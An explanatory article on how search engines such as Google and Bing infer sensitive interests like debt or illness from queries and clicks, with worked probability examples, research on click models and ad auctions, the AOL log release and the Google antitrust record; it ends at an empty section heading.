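# How Search Engines Learn Sensitive Interests from Queries and Clicks, and How That Learning Can Be Detected

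## What does it mean for a search engine to learn a sensitive interest?

Search engines such as Google and Bing tailor what they show to the person searching. They use the current query, the person's searches from a few minutes earlier and, in many cases, a stored record that goes back months. Much of this is useful, but it becomes a privacy problem when the engine starts to act on a sensitive topic that the user never meant to disclose. A sensitive topic is one that the user would not want linked to them, such as an illness, a debt or a sexual orientation.

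Suppose a woman in money trouble types "clear your debts" into a search engine. The result page contains organic results, which are unpaid links ranked by how well they seem to answer the query, and adverts, which companies pay for. She clicks a link about consolidating loans, reads for a minute, then goes back and types a vaguer query, "help and advice". A new parent or someone with a leaking roof could type the same words, but her second result page shows adverts for insolvency firms.

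The scene is invented, but its parts come from real experiments. Mac Aonghusa and Leith (2015), in *Don't let Google know I'm lonely*, ran scripted sessions on Google and Bing in which an automated browser searched on a topic such as bankruptcy and repeated the query "help and advice" at intervals. They write one step of a session as a triple, $\Omega_j = (q_j, p_j, l_j)$, where $q_j$ is the query, $p_j$ is the page returned, and $l_j$ is the item the user clicked. A session is a series of such steps by one user within a short time, typically under twenty minutes in their experiments. The triple includes the click because it adds evidence about what the user wanted. The wording of a query like "clear your debts" already points to a topic, but the user's choice of one link over the others reveals something more. The record of these choices is called click feedback.

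The engine has learned her interest in debt if her earlier activity has raised the weight the system gives to that topic for her. No employee has to read her queries, and the software does not need a field marked "bankrupt". Mac Aonghusa and Leith leave open whether their topics match any category inside the engine. The insolvency adverts suggest that the engine has learned her interest, but they do not prove it, because adverts can appear on a page for several reasons.

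### Query, session and profile

In the simplest case, the search engine chooses an advert using only the current query. Google's *How personalized ads work*, a help page, gives the example of a user who sees an advert for a local plumber while searching for plumbing services. This is a contextual advert, and choosing it requires no record of earlier queries. If insolvency firms have paid to appear whenever anyone types "help and advice", then everyone who types it sees their adverts, and the woman would have seen them whatever her first query was.

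A second route is session context, which is what the engine carries over from earlier queries in the same session. Google says on the same help page that someone who searches for "umbrellas" soon after "patio furniture" may see adverts for patio umbrellas instead of golf umbrellas. Earlier queries can also affect predictions in the search box. After a search for chocolate cake, according to Google's *How Search works with your activity*, typing "how to make" is more likely to bring up a prediction about chocolate frosting. The opening scene follows the same pattern, with debt in place of cake and "help and advice" in place of "how to make".

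The long-term profile is what the engine stores about a user across sessions. Google's *Manage Personalized Recommendations in Search services* describes how tennis results move up for someone who often searches for tennis, and how an AI-written answer may explain physics with a tennis example. A profile built on one service can also be used on another, so a person who looks up recipes on Google Search may later see a cooking advert on YouTube. In the debt case, the insolvency firms would reappear weeks later, beside a search unrelated to money.

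Google uses the word "personalized" more narrowly than many users would expect. The word covers the use of a long-term profile but not of searches from the current session, so Google classes the patio umbrella advert as *non-personalized*. With personalised recommendations switched off, Google still uses recent searches "to understand the context of what you're looking for right now". A user can therefore turn the setting off, read the note "Results are not personalized" at the foot of the page, and still see results influenced by her debt query of five minutes ago. Google does not hide this, and private browsing does not prevent it. A Google help page archived in 2022 warned that people browsing privately might see results based on other searches in the same browsing session.

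The current session may well matter more than long-term history for someone with a new and sudden worry. *Attentive Long Short-Term Preference Modeling for Personalized Product Search* (2018) summarises earlier research on web search that combined both kinds of history. Long-term behaviour helped substantially at the start of a session, but behaviour within the session supplied most of the gains as the session went on. Having never searched for anything about debt before therefore gives a person little protection, because after a few queries the session is the engine's better source of information.

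The woman could roughly separate the routes herself. If "help and advice" brings up insolvency firms in a fresh browser that has never carried a debt query, the engine is responding to the phrase itself. If they appear only straight after the debt query, the engine is using what she typed earlier in the session. If they still appear the next week, before she has typed anything more about money, the engine is using some lasting record. Proper experiments make this comparison in a more elaborate way and repeat it many times, since one advert on one page could be chance.

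The fresh browser also screens out a different kind of learning, which draws on everyone's clicks. If most people who type "help and advice" go on to click a debt charity, the engine can move that charity up the page for all of them, including those without debts. The engine has then learned about the phrase rather than about any one user. Companies have long used their logs this way. In *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*, Barbaro and Zeller (2006) report that the internet provider AOL said it kept each user's queries for a month, partly so that users could look back at them and partly to improve its search technology. A single click can both help move the charity up the page for other users and add to the engine's data about the person who clicked.

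### From stated interests to inferred ones

Google's personalised search first relied on interests that people stated themselves. The version released on Google Labs, the company's experimental site, on 29 March 2004 let searchers "specify what interests them", according to a press release reprinted in Battelle Media's *Google Says* (2004). By June 2005 Google was inferring interests instead, and Google (2005) announced that the service would order results by what it "learns from the user's prior search history". According to Google's *Privacy Policy for Personalized Search* (2005), this required saving the user's queries, the results they clicked, and the date and time of each search. Users still had to sign up for an account. The public got its first close look at such records in August 2006, when news organisations reported that AOL had posted about 20 million of its users' queries on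 a research site. On 4 December 2009, Google dropped the account requirement and began tailoring results for signed-out users as well. To do this it used a cookie (a small identifying file in the browser) and, as eWeek's *google opens personalized results to all* reported, up to 180 days of queries and clicked results. Users who did not want this had to opt out. The New York Times' *Google Expands User Profiling* described the change as extending advert targeting as well as search results.

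### Identification and distinguishability

The AOL release is the standard example of how search logs can identify people even after their names are removed. AOL, which later apologised, had replaced each user's screen name with a number, but it used the same number for all of that person's searches between March and May 2006. The file covered about 658,000 people and included the time of each search and the domain names of the sites they visited from the results. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission. The EFF's *Request for Investigation and Complaint for Injunctive Relief* lists 175 searches that appeared to contain Social Security numbers and more than 10,000 that appeared to contain street addresses. Searches without such details could also identify a person. User 4417749 had looked for landscapers in Lilburn,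 Georgia, for several people with the surname Arnold, and for homes sold in a particular subdivision. Barbaro and Zeller used these searches to identify Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, who confirmed that they were hers.

Somebody identified Arnold by going from a record to a name. The insolvency adverts involve no such step. Mac Aonghusa and Leith call the threat they study *distinguishability*. They reason that a search company earns money when users click on adverts, and that users click more on adverts that match their interests. A company that wants revenue will therefore try to work out which commercially valuable topics a user probably cares about, and it doesn't need her name for that. This becomes a problem when she regards one of those topics as sensitive.

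Learning a sensitive interest can harm a user even if the search engine doesn't know who she is, because the people near her do. If an advert for an insolvency firm appears on a shared family computer or her screen at work, anyone who sees it can link her to the topic. *It wasn't me! Plausible Deniability in Web Search* (2016) describes this harm as a loss of plausible deniability, the user's ability to assert or deny an interest in a topic.

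Google assures users that advertisers learn only that someone met their targeting criteria, never which users did, but this assurance weakens once a user clicks on an advert. Mac Aonghusa and Leith cite a 2010 study by Guha and colleagues in which more than half of the adverts aimed exclusively at gay men had content that was neutral about sexual orientation. A man who clicks on one of these adverts tells the advertiser which group the targeting put him in, and has no way of knowing that he has done so. If he then fills in an order form, the advertiser also has his name, so distinguishability has led to identification. How often this can happen depends on which topics a search engine lets advertisers target.

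Thelma Arnold's search log also bears on distinguishability. Her queries included "hand tremors", "dry mouth" and "bipolar". A reader of the log might have concluded that she was seriously ill, and an engine might have chosen adverts on that basis. She told reporters that she looked up illnesses for her friends, to ease their worries. An engine that linked her to bipolar disorder would have correctly identified her interest in the topic, but anyone who inferred from the link that she had the disorder would have been wrong. A mistaken inference of this kind can be as unwelcome as an accurate one, and perhaps harder to dispel.

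None of this requires an account. An account makes a long record easier to keep, but a browser cookie can also keep one, combining the searches of everyone who uses that browser. Google's current setting for signed-out users, "Search customization", draws on "searches from this browser", and a separate setting governs the adverts they see. Google (2011) stressed that signed-out users could opt out. They still can, but the choice applies only to the browser or device on which they make it. According to Search Engine Land's *Google Now Personalizes Everyone's Search Results*, in the early years of the signed-out record users could delete their history but not view it.

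Clearing the cookie removes the old record but doesn't affect the current session. Mac Aonghusa and Leith ran their scripts for both registered users and an anonymous one, wiping cookies, history and cache between runs, and found signs of learning at broadly similar rates. They concluded that anonymity gives little protection within a single session, because the session is enough to reveal its topic. This is roughly what one should expect when the threat is linking a user to a topic, since the woman with the debts supplied that link in her first query.

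### What an outsider can see

The companies' own machines hold the evidence that would settle most of these questions directly, including the ranking code, the stored records, and any scores the system attaches to a user. Outsiders must rely on black-box tests, which use only a system's inputs and outputs. The tester chooses the queries and clicks, saves the result pages, and looks for differences that the inputs can explain. A probe query is a fixed, ambiguous query repeated during a session, such as "help and advice" in the Dublin experiments. Because its wording never changes, a change in its result page must have some other cause.

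That cause may be a routine update. Google says that it adds new material to its index all the time and that ranking updates reach its data centres at different moments, so people searching minutes apart can get different results. A black-box test therefore needs comparison sessions that are exposed to the same changes but don't include the sensitive queries.

Comparison sessions cannot detect learning that never affects the results page. Google, for example, has split previously overlapping controls in two. *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations* explains that users now control separately whether Google saves their history and whether it uses that history for recommendations. If a user leaves saving on and turns recommendations off, Google keeps a growing record of her queries but, by its own account, does not use it to personalise her results, although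 old searches may still appear as suggestions in the search box. A tester who sees only result pages might be unable to distinguish her from a user with no record.

Mac Aonghusa and Leith expect adverts, at least, to reveal what a search engine has learned. They argue that a company that maximises revenue and has inferred a saleable interest is "obliged" to use it when selecting adverts. This is persuasive for debt, because lenders and insolvency firms want to reach people in debt. It is less persuasive for topics on which nobody wants to advertise or the engine's own rules forbid adverts, because the engine could infer the interest without changing the page. Their probes also sample only some steps of a session, so a test can miss what happens in between. Mac Aonghusa and Leith therefore regard the measured risk as a lower bound on the user's real exposure, unless one assumes that the probes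 catch everything.

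## How does an engine update its picture of a user from queries and clicks?

A search engine that adapts to its user maps the words of each query to the topics they might concern, combines those topics with what it already holds about the person, chooses results and adverts, and records what the person does with them. That record affects how it handles the next query. Search companies keep most of the details secret, but Microsoft researchers have published working versions of several steps and tested them on real Bing logs, and an antitrust case has revealed how part of Google's system works.

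### From words to topics

The engine first needs a way to represent what a query is about. *Probabilistic Models for Personalizing Web Search* (Sontag, Collins-Thompson and colleagues, 2012) used a fixed list of topics, such as "Sports" and "Arts/Movies", from the Open Directory Project, a hand-compiled catalogue of the web. A classifier gave each web page a probability for each topic. The paper then estimated how often each word occurs in searches on each topic, using half a billion queries from a month of search logs and the pages people clicked after typing them. Multiplying the estimates for the words in a query gives $\Pr(q \mid T)$, the probability that someone searching on topic $T$ would type the query $q$.

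The other ingredient is the user's history. Sontag and colleagues averaged the topics of the pages a user had clicked in the past. They treated this average as the probability, before any new query arrives, that the user's next search will concern each topic. They wrote it as $\Pr(T \mid \theta_u)$, where $\theta_u$ stands for the profile of user $u$. Bayes' rule joins the two:

$$\Pr(T \mid \theta_u, q) = \frac{\Pr(T \mid \theta_u)\,\Pr(q \mid T)}{\sum_{T'} \Pr(T' \mid \theta_u)\,\Pr(q \mid T')}$$

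The numerator is large when the user often searches for the topic and people searching for it often use these words. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one.

When a typical Bing user searched for "kevin murphy", the most likely topic was business, with a probability of 0.213, and the top result was a hair stylist's site. For one of the paper's authors, a computer scientist, the system gave artificial intelligence a probability of 0.663. It moved the home page of a researcher called Kevin Murphy from thirteenth place to first, although nothing in the query mentioned computers. The query "help and advice" is similarly ambiguous, and a history of clicks on debt pages could lead an engine to treat it as a search about insolvency.

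### The arithmetic of one session

This example returns to the woman with the debts and follows one topic, whether she herself is concerned with getting out of debt. Searching on behalf of a friend or for an essay does not count. The example assumes that 2% of the engine's users have this concern and that the engine has no other information about her. The numbers in this example are illustrations, not measurements.

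The sum is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. A probability of 2% gives odds of 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204. Each query multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{\Pr(\text{query} \mid \text{concern})}{\Pr(\text{query} \mid \text{no concern})}$$

A ratio of 10 means people with the concern are ten times as likely to type the query as people without it. Odds of $o$ correspond to a probability of $o/(1+o)$.

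| Step | Likelihood ratio | Odds after the step | Probability after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any query | – | 0.020 | 2.0% |
| "clear your debts" | 10 | 0.204 | 16.9% |
| "debt consolidation loans" | 6 | 1.22 | 55.0% |
| "how to declare bankruptcy" | 4 | 4.90 | 83.0% |
| "weather tomorrow" | 0.8 | 3.92 | 79.7% |

The first query raises the probability that she has the concern more than eightfold, but only to about 17%. Two more queries raise it to 83%.

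The ratios fall from 10 to 4 because the later queries partly repeat the evidence from the first. Someone who types "clear your debts" for an essay may well look up bankruptcy next. An engine that ignored this overlap and used a ratio of 10 each time would reach 95% on the same three queries. Simple models are prone to this overconfidence. The word-by-word multiplication in Sontag and colleagues' model has the same weakness within a single query, since words like "debt" and "consolidation" tend to appear together.

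The weather query barely changes the engine's estimate, because people in debt check the weather too. Its ratio is slightly below 1 only because someone who devotes a fifth of her searches to debt has a smaller share left for other topics. At that rate, it would take about 25 unrelated queries to cancel the three revealing ones, unless the engine also discounts old evidence.

An engine can change a user's results while the probability it assigns to a topic is still low. Sontag and colleagues re-ranked pages by multiplying each page's ordinary relevance score by a factor that compares how well the page's topic fits this user's likely intent with how well it fits the intent of a typical person typing the same query. If the two intents are the same, the factor is 1 and the ranking doesn't change. If a topic is much likelier for this user than for others, pages about it get a large boost, even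 when its probability is low. This would apply to the woman after one query, if the probability for the typical person who types "help and advice" is still 2%.

The method had a modest effect on average when Sontag and colleagues tested it on about 102,000 ambiguous one-word queries. Their best version changed the position of the result the user had settled on in about 11% of the queries.

### Why a click is biased evidence

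A click can change the estimate in the same way as a query. Suppose a debt charity's link is at the top of the page, and 30% of people with the concern click it but only 10% of people without it do. A click then has a likelihood ratio of 3, and raises the probability that the woman has the concern from 83% to about 94%. If she doesn't click, the ratio is 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, and the probability falls from 83% to 79%.

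If the link is near the bottom, where only one person in ten looks, the click rates fall to 3% and 1%. A click still has a ratio of 3, but the absence of one now has a ratio of 0.97/0.99, which is so close to 1 that it is almost no evidence about her interest. She probably never saw the link. An engine that ignored position would treat the missing click as a lack of interest.

This calculation rests on the examination hypothesis, which holds that a person clicks a link only if they look at it and then find it appealing. Joachims (2002) pointed out in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* that almost nobody will click a result at rank 10,000, even if it is the best page on the web for the query. He also cited data from a university search engine whose users had tried three ranking methods. People who judged the results directly found large differences in quality between the methods,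 yet the average rank of the clicked links was nearly the same for all three. Users seemed to pick the most promising of the first few links, regardless of their quality.

Clicks depend on which results the engine displays as well as on their position, so an early guess about a user can reinforce itself. If the engine already guesses that she is interested in debt, it shows her more debt links and adverts, which give her more chances to confirm the guess. If it shows her nothing about redecorating, she can't reveal an interest in that by clicking.

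Some clicks are also mistakes, and a common way to filter them out is by time. Sontag and colleagues counted a click as "satisfied" if the user made no further click for at least 30 seconds, or if it was the last click on a result in the session. The woman who read about consolidating loans for a minute passes this test. The second condition is cruder, because someone who closes the browser when a colleague walks in is recorded the same way as someone who found what she wanted. This may not be so rare when the topic is embarrassing.

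### How clicks train a ranking

Joachims's solution was to read clicks as relative preferences between links rather than as absolute judgments. In his example, a user searches for "support vector machine" and clicks the links ranked 1, 3 and 7. If she read from the top, she saw link 2 and passed over it before choosing link 3, so she probably prefers link 3 to link 2. By the same reasoning, she probably prefers link 7 to links 2, 4, 5 and 6. The click on link 1 yields no preference because no link ranked above it.

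These pairs can train a ranking. Each combination of query and page becomes a list of features $\phi(q,d)$, such as how many words the query shares with the page's title, and the ranker gives it a score $w \cdot \phi(q,d)$, where $w$ is a list of weights. Training looks for weights that satisfy as many of the observed preferences as possible, so that for instance

$$w \cdot \phi(q, d_3) > w \cdot \phi(q, d_2)$$

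Every pair this method produces favours a lower link over a higher one, so a ranker that learned from nothing else might reverse good rankings. Joachims added artificial pairs that favoured each clicked page over 50 others drawn at random, partly to keep the learned ranking close to the original.

He tried it in late 2001 on about 20 researchers and students at the University of Dortmund, after training on 260 of their queries. He mixed the learned ranking with Google's on one page, so that users could not tell which had supplied a link. On 29 queries they clicked more of the learned ranking's top links, on 13 they clicked more of Google's, and on the other 46 they clicked equally on both or not at all. The test was small, but the difference was statistically significant. The system gave one of its largest positive weights to links to CiteSeer, a library of scientific papers. Nobody had told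 it that its users were academics; it learned to favor these links from their clicks.

Later click models estimate the effect of position instead of working around it. Many companies now use a "two-tower" model, which consists of two neural networks. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, cite versions built for search at Airbnb and the Russian company Yandex, and for video recommendation at YouTube. One network scores how relevant a page is to the query, and the other scores the circumstances, such as the page's position or the type of device. In the basic form, the probability of a click on document $d$ at rank $k$ is

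$$P(C=1 \mid q,d,k) = \sigma(\theta_k + \gamma_{q,d})$$

where $\theta_k$ is the score for the position, $\gamma_{q,d}$ is the score for relevance, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. During training the model adds the two scores to predict clicks. When it ranks pages for real users, it drops the position score and keeps only relevance.

This works only if the data can separate the position score from the relevance score. Suppose a debt charity always appears first and a law firm always second. Adding 1 to the score for first place and subtracting 1 from the charity's relevance leaves the predicted clicks unchanged, so more of the same data can't show whether people like the charity or just click whatever comes first. If the engine sometimes shows the charity second, it can resolve the ambiguity between those two positions, because any shift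 in their scores must then be the same for both. Hager and colleagues prove that the engine can separate the scores if a chain of swaps links all the positions, or if pages with similar features appear at neighbouring ranks. It does not need to show every page in every position.

A good ranking can therefore produce poor training data, since it keeps the best pages at the top. Earlier studies found that two-tower models did worse when they learned from clicks on results from better search systems. Hager and colleagues attribute part of this to pages rarely changing position. They argue that the rest arises when the model describes user behaviour imperfectly and its errors correlate with the positions the old ranking gave pages. Giving some clicks more weight than others in training reduces the problem. Their experiments used simulated clicks, so the size of the effect on a live engine is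 uncertain.

Engines use these methods mostly to learn what people in general want. One person produces far too few clicks to measure the effect of position, so an engine has to use other people's clicks to correct for it when interpreting hers. An engine that swaps results to collect better data will also sometimes show two people different pages for reasons unrelated to either of them, which complicates testing from outside.

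### The session and the longer record

In the worked example, the engine started with no data about the woman. Usually an engine has some, and the system must weight last month's behaviour against that of the last ten minutes. In *Modeling the Impact of Short- and Long-Term Behavior on Search Personalization*, Bennett, White and colleagues (2012) measured this trade-off using eight weeks of Bing logs from the summer of 2011. The logs covered about 155,000 users and 10.4 million sessions, with a session ending after 30 minutes without activity.

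The researchers built the same features from different periods of each user's history. Some features counted the user's earlier clicks on a page, and others compared the page's topics with those of pages the user had clicked before. One version of the ranker used only the current session, another used only the weeks before it, and a third combined both periods. A fourth used all three sets of features and learned how much weight to give each. Every version re-ranked Bing's top ten results, and the researchers checked whether results with satisfied clicks moved up.

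As in the research summarised earlier, the older record mattered less and the session mattered more as the user entered more queries. By the fifth query, session data accounted for half of the gain from personalisation. The ranker that learned its own weights did best overall. Bennett and colleagues suggest that an engine may sometimes do better by ignoring the user's history when the current task is unlike their usual ones. Searching about a sudden illness or a first missed mortgage payment would be such a task.

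The researchers tried giving older queries less weight, multiplying by 0.95 for each step back in time, so that a query twenty steps older counted for a little over a third as much. Rankers with and without this decay did about equally well. Over six weeks or so, an engine designed only to give good results therefore has little reason to discount old queries, including sensitive ones. Personalisation changed the measured quality of the ranking for only about 5% of queries when it used session data alone, and 9% when it used all the data.

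The sample somewhat favours the long-term record because it included only people with at least one satisfied click in each of six consecutive weeks. An engine has less data on someone who searches rarely or clears her cookies. Bing had also switched off its other personalisation for the sessions in the study, so the results describe a research system rather than what Bing's users were getting.

### From topics to vectors

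The systems of 2012 kept profiles that a person could read, such as a list of topics with a number beside each. Neural networks made the profile harder to read. They turn a query or a page into a vector, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. "Can't pay my rent" can then have a vector close to that of "eviction help", although the two phrases share no words. An engine can represent a user as a vector too by combining the vectors of her past queries and clicks, and it can give more weight to those that resemble the current query. The 2018 study of product search mentioned earlier used an attention mechanism to do this weighting for both recent and long-term preferences.

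Google's use of vectors is partly public because of the antitrust case *United States v. Google*. In its opinion on remedies, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) described RankEmbed, a family of deep-learning models that can match a query to a page even when the query lacks the expected words. Google trains these models on a portion of 70 days of search logs and on quality scores from human raters. They need a hundredth of the data that earlier ranking models needed and give better results, particularly for rare queries. People in unusual trouble tend to type rare queries, so RankEmbed probably makes their queries easier to interpret. However, the court's account of RankEmbed does not mention a vector for each user.

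Language models can use a user's history more directly, because an engine can include recent queries, or a summary of the user's interests, as text alongside the question. Google's example of an AI-written answer that explains physics through tennis must involve something like this, although its help page does not explain how it works. Chatbots with memory go further by saving facts about a user for later conversations. As for training, Google does not use clicks and queries to pre-train its base Gemini models, according to testimony in the case. It considered doing so but decided that the benefit was not worth the cost. Google does use "Search data" to train the version of Gemini that writes the AI Overviews above its results, but the plaintiffs never established what kind of data this was or how much it mattered.

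An engine that represents users as vectors stores numbers that place a user near other people who clicked on insolvency firms. Those numbers are enough to choose her next advert, even if the engine never stores the word "debt" beside her name.

### How adverts turn a guess into money

An advertiser on a search engine typically pays only when someone clicks. Showing advert $a$ therefore earns the engine, on average, something like

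$$\text{expected revenue} = b_a \times \hat{p}_a$$

where $b_a$ is what the advertiser bids for a click and $\hat{p}_a$ is the predicted click rate, the engine's estimate of the probability that this person will click. Real auctions are more complicated. They usually also take the quality of the advert into account, and the winner often pays less than it bid. But the product of bid and predicted click rate is the core of it.

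When the woman types "help and advice", two hypothetical firms bid to show her an advert. A general advice app bids £2 per click, and 2% of people click its advert whatever their circumstances, so each showing earns the search engine 4p on average. An insolvency firm bids £8 per click, and 5% of people with a debt concern click its advert, compared with 0.2% of everyone else.

| What came before "help and advice" | Probability of a debt concern | Predicted click rate, insolvency firm | Expected revenue per showing |
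|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0% | 0.30% | 2.4p |
| "clear your debts" | 16.9% | 1.01% | 8.1p |
| All three debt queries | 83.0% | 4.19% | 33.5p |

With no history, the app wins by 4p to 2.4p. After a single revealing query, the insolvency firm wins comfortably, although the woman probably has no debt problem. The firm overtakes the app once the probability that she has one passes just over 6%. High bids make it profitable to act on less certain guesses, and firms tend to bid high for customers who are worth a lot to them, as someone facing insolvency may be.

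An engine that predicts clicks well can pick up signs that a user is in debt without setting out to find them. If people with similar recent queries click on insolvency adverts more often, an accurate predictor will learn the pattern, and an engine that ignores it will forgo revenue. The District Court accepted this commercial logic, which also underlies Mac Aonghusa and Leith's argument that a search company will use what it has learned. Later experiments measured how much a user's own clicks change the adverts shown.

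Google also gets feedback on what people do after they leave the results page. Advertisers send it what it calls conversion data, which record whether someone made a purchase, how long they stayed on a site or, in some cases, whether they visited a shop. Google matches these records to clicks to judge whether an advert had value. An insolvency firm that reports which visitors filled in a form would therefore help train the system that chooses who sees its adverts next.

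### What the public record shows about Google and Bing

The best evidence about a working engine concerns clicks pooled from all users. The District Court described Navboost, which a witness called "just a giant table", as a tally of which web results people click for each query. Google trains it on 13 months of queries and clicks from users worldwide, an amount that Bing would need more than 17 years to collect. A larger log called Glue includes the Navboost data and also covers the rest of the page, such as maps and images. For each search, it records the query, its language, the user's location and device type, what the page displayed, and what the user clicked or hovered over and for how long. The court's broader category of interaction data also includes whether a user returns from a page and how quickly.

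By this description, Navboost stores information about queries and pages. The woman's own clicks would be a tiny part of the total, and the system as described doesn't require a record of her in particular. The evidence that Google also keeps and uses individual histories comes from its own help pages, where the company acknowledges this only in general terms. The court record gives more detail, but about the pooled data. Neither source explains how Google combines the two kinds of data when it ranks a page.

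Pooled data is still built from personal data. The court ordered Google to share the data behind Glue and RankEmbed with qualified competitors, and privacy experts for both sides agreed that doing so without safeguards would expose sensitive information. As with the AOL logs, removing names is not enough. The judge gave the example of a search from a small town about a rare health condition, which could identify someone even without a name. One safeguard is k-anonymity, which releases a record only if at least $k$ people share it. When Google disclosed search data under European rules, its privacy filters removed 99% of the queries. Courthouse News' *Federal judge largely sides with DOJ in finalizing remedy for Google search* (2025) reported that how to share the data safely was still in dispute when the judge released the final terms in December 2025.

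The plaintiffs also asked for the data behind Google's predicted click rates and the rest of its advert auction. The court refused, partly because the request included confidential data from advertisers and partly because the court lacked basic information about what the request would cover. The opinion therefore gives the least detail about advertising, the part of Google with the strongest reason to infer a user's interests. It does not state whether the click predictor uses the previous ten queries or the previous ten months of activity, or how much either can affect the adverts shown.

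The published studies on Bing show what Microsoft's researchers could do with its logs more than a decade ago, but not which of those methods Bing adopted. These sources also don't establish what happens to sensitive topics. An engine could avoid inferring them, infer them but not sell adverts based on them, or leave them out of a readable profile while keeping the same information in a vector.

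## Which sensitive topics can searches expose, and what rules apply?

Some searches name a sensitive topic outright, and an engine needs no statistics to connect "how to declare bankruptcy" with money trouble. Other searches reveal something sensitive only as a pattern over weeks or months. If someone looks up indigestion in March, back pain in April and itchy skin in May, a system trained on millions of search histories may detect the order in which the symptoms of a serious illness tend to appear.

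Users can avoid typing a revealing query, or type it on someone else's computer. They can't do this when a pattern of queries reveals the topic, because they don't know which queries belong to the pattern and, if the topic is their health, may not yet know that they are ill.

### Inferring an illness before the diagnosis

*Screening for Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma Using Signals From Web Search Logs* (Paparrizos, White and Horvitz, 2016) tested whether Bing's logs contain early signs of pancreatic cancer. Doctors often find this disease too late to treat because its first symptoms are vague. The logs, from October 2013 to May 2015, identified browsers, not people, so the researchers could not check medical records. Instead, they looked for queries that reported a diagnosis, such as "Just diagnosed with pancreatic cancer".

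The researchers started with 9.2 million people who had searched for pancreatic cancer or one of its symptoms. They dropped anyone who devoted more than a fifth of their queries to health, assuming these people probably worked in health care. About 480,000 of those left had searched for pancreatic cancer, and 3,203 of them had typed a first-person announcement. The positive cases were the 1,072 of these who had looked up at least one symptom beforehand. The negative cases were about three million people who had searched for symptoms but never for pancreatic cancer. The researchers then hid the announcement and the week before it, and trained a classifier to separate the two groups using the earlier searches.

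The most useful clue was the number of different symptoms a person had looked up, but the order of the searches also mattered. A search for back pain was slight evidence against the disease, since back pain is common and usually has another cause, but a search for back pain followed by one for yellowing skin or eyes was evidence for it. The classifier also used estimates of each person's age and gender. These estimates, and the labels marking queries as health-related, came from classifiers Bing had already developed, so Microsoft could infer demographic traits and spot health queries before this study began.

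When tested on people who were not in its training data, the classifier identified 5% to 15% of positive cases while wrongly flagging between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 negative cases. Among people with long enough histories, the strictest setting identified 7.1% of cases one week before the announcement. It still identified 6.5% when tested 21 weeks before.

The weakness is that the study inferred diagnoses from sentences people typed. Nobody confirmed that any of the 1,072 people had cancer, and a patient who never typed such a sentence could not be counted as a positive case. Later searches do support the labels. In the following weeks, more than 40% of the positive group searched for treatments, often by technical names such as "Whipple procedure", while only 0.5% of the negative group ever did.

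### What the error rate means for a rare disease

A later literature review, *Harnessing Internet Search Data as a Potential Tool for Medical Diagnosis*, describes the method as a possible complement to ordinary diagnosis and repeats that its false-positive rates are "extremely low". The false-positive rate is the share of healthy people whom the classifier flags. When few people have the disease, the share of flagged people who are healthy can be far higher than that rate.

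In the 2017 BMJ article *Can search engine data predict pancreatic cancer?*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer imagined 100,000 users, 10 of whom have an undetected cancer. A classifier that finds 10% of cases flags one of the 10. If it also wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the others, it adds about 10 healthy people. Of the 11 people who get a warning, 10 don't have the disease.

The odds calculation used earlier for the woman with the debts gives the general rule:

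$$\text{odds after a flag} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{detection rate}}{\text{false-positive rate}}$$

*Identification of patients at risk for pancreatic cancer in a 3-year timeframe* reports an incidence of 13.2 per 100,000 people, or odds of about 0.000132. At the strict end of the reported range, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.00001, or 5,000, which raises the odds to 0.66 and a flagged person's probability of having the disease to about 40%. At the loose end, the ratio is 0.15/0.0001, or 1,500, and the probability is about 17%.

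The table puts these figures on a common scale of one million users, beside those from the study's own sample.

| Setting | People with the disease | Correct flags | False flags | Flagged people who have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study's sample, strict threshold | 354 | 17 | 10 | 63% |
| General population, strict threshold | 132 | 7 | 10 | 40% |
| General population, loose threshold | 132 | 20 | 100 | 17% |
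| Gigerenzer's example | 100 | 10 | 100 | 9% |

The first row rescales a result from Paparrizos and colleagues, who reported 52 correct alerts and 30 false ones. Their result looks better than the rescaled one mainly because positive cases made up about 1 in 2,800 of their sample, compared with 1 in 7,600 at the population rate. Neither result quite fits a working search engine. People who look up several symptoms are more likely to be ill than the general public, so the rescaled figure of 40% may be too low for them.

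Even the least accurate of these flags would tell an engine a lot, since it raises the probability that a person is a case from about one in ten thousand to about one in eleven. Most of the people flagged would still not be cases. The lack of a flag would not rule out a case either, because the classifier misses at least 85% of them.

The accuracy an inference needs depends on its use. A false medical alarm can cause weeks of fear and unnecessary scans, so Paparrizos and colleagues concentrated on very low false-positive rates. A badly aimed advert costs the advertiser almost nothing. When the classifier is set to wrongly flag 1% of healthy people, it finds about 30% of cases, a likelihood ratio of 30. A flagged person then has roughly a 0.4% chance of having the disease. No doctor would act on that, but a company selling cancer insurance or private scans might pay for an audience with thirty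 times the usual share of future patients. The study was meant to find out whether a search engine could warn people to see a doctor, and it contains no evidence that Bing sold adverts this way.

### What a click can tell an advertiser

Any inference in the pancreatic study stayed inside Microsoft, but adverts can reveal one to outsiders. On adverts aimed at gay men, Mac Aonghusa and Leith cited *Challenges in Measuring Online Advertising Systems* (Guha, Cheng and Francis, 2010), which developed ways to measure how advertising networks use information about people. Because adverts vary a great deal even when nothing about the user has changed, the paper proposed measures that hold up under heavy noise.

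The adverts shown only to gay men appeared on Facebook, where users could state whether they were interested in men or women. They are evidence about targeting based on users' own profiles, not about what a search engine inferred. One was for a nursing degree, and nothing in its text indicated that the advertiser was targeting gay men.

The college asks the network to show its advert only to men interested in men, and gives that campaign its own web link. The network doesn't reveal who these men are, but anyone who clicks the advert arrives through that link, so the college can infer that he matched the criteria. Its website can store a cookie in his browser and log his IP address even before he fills in a form with his name.

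A search engine can leak the same information without a profile of the user. Advertisers bid on the wording of queries, so a firm that pays to appear beside "how to come out to my parents" knows roughly what its visitors typed, even if its advert is for something unrelated, such as flights. Any inference about a visitor may be wrong, since a worried friend could have typed the query.

### The sleep-apnoea adverts

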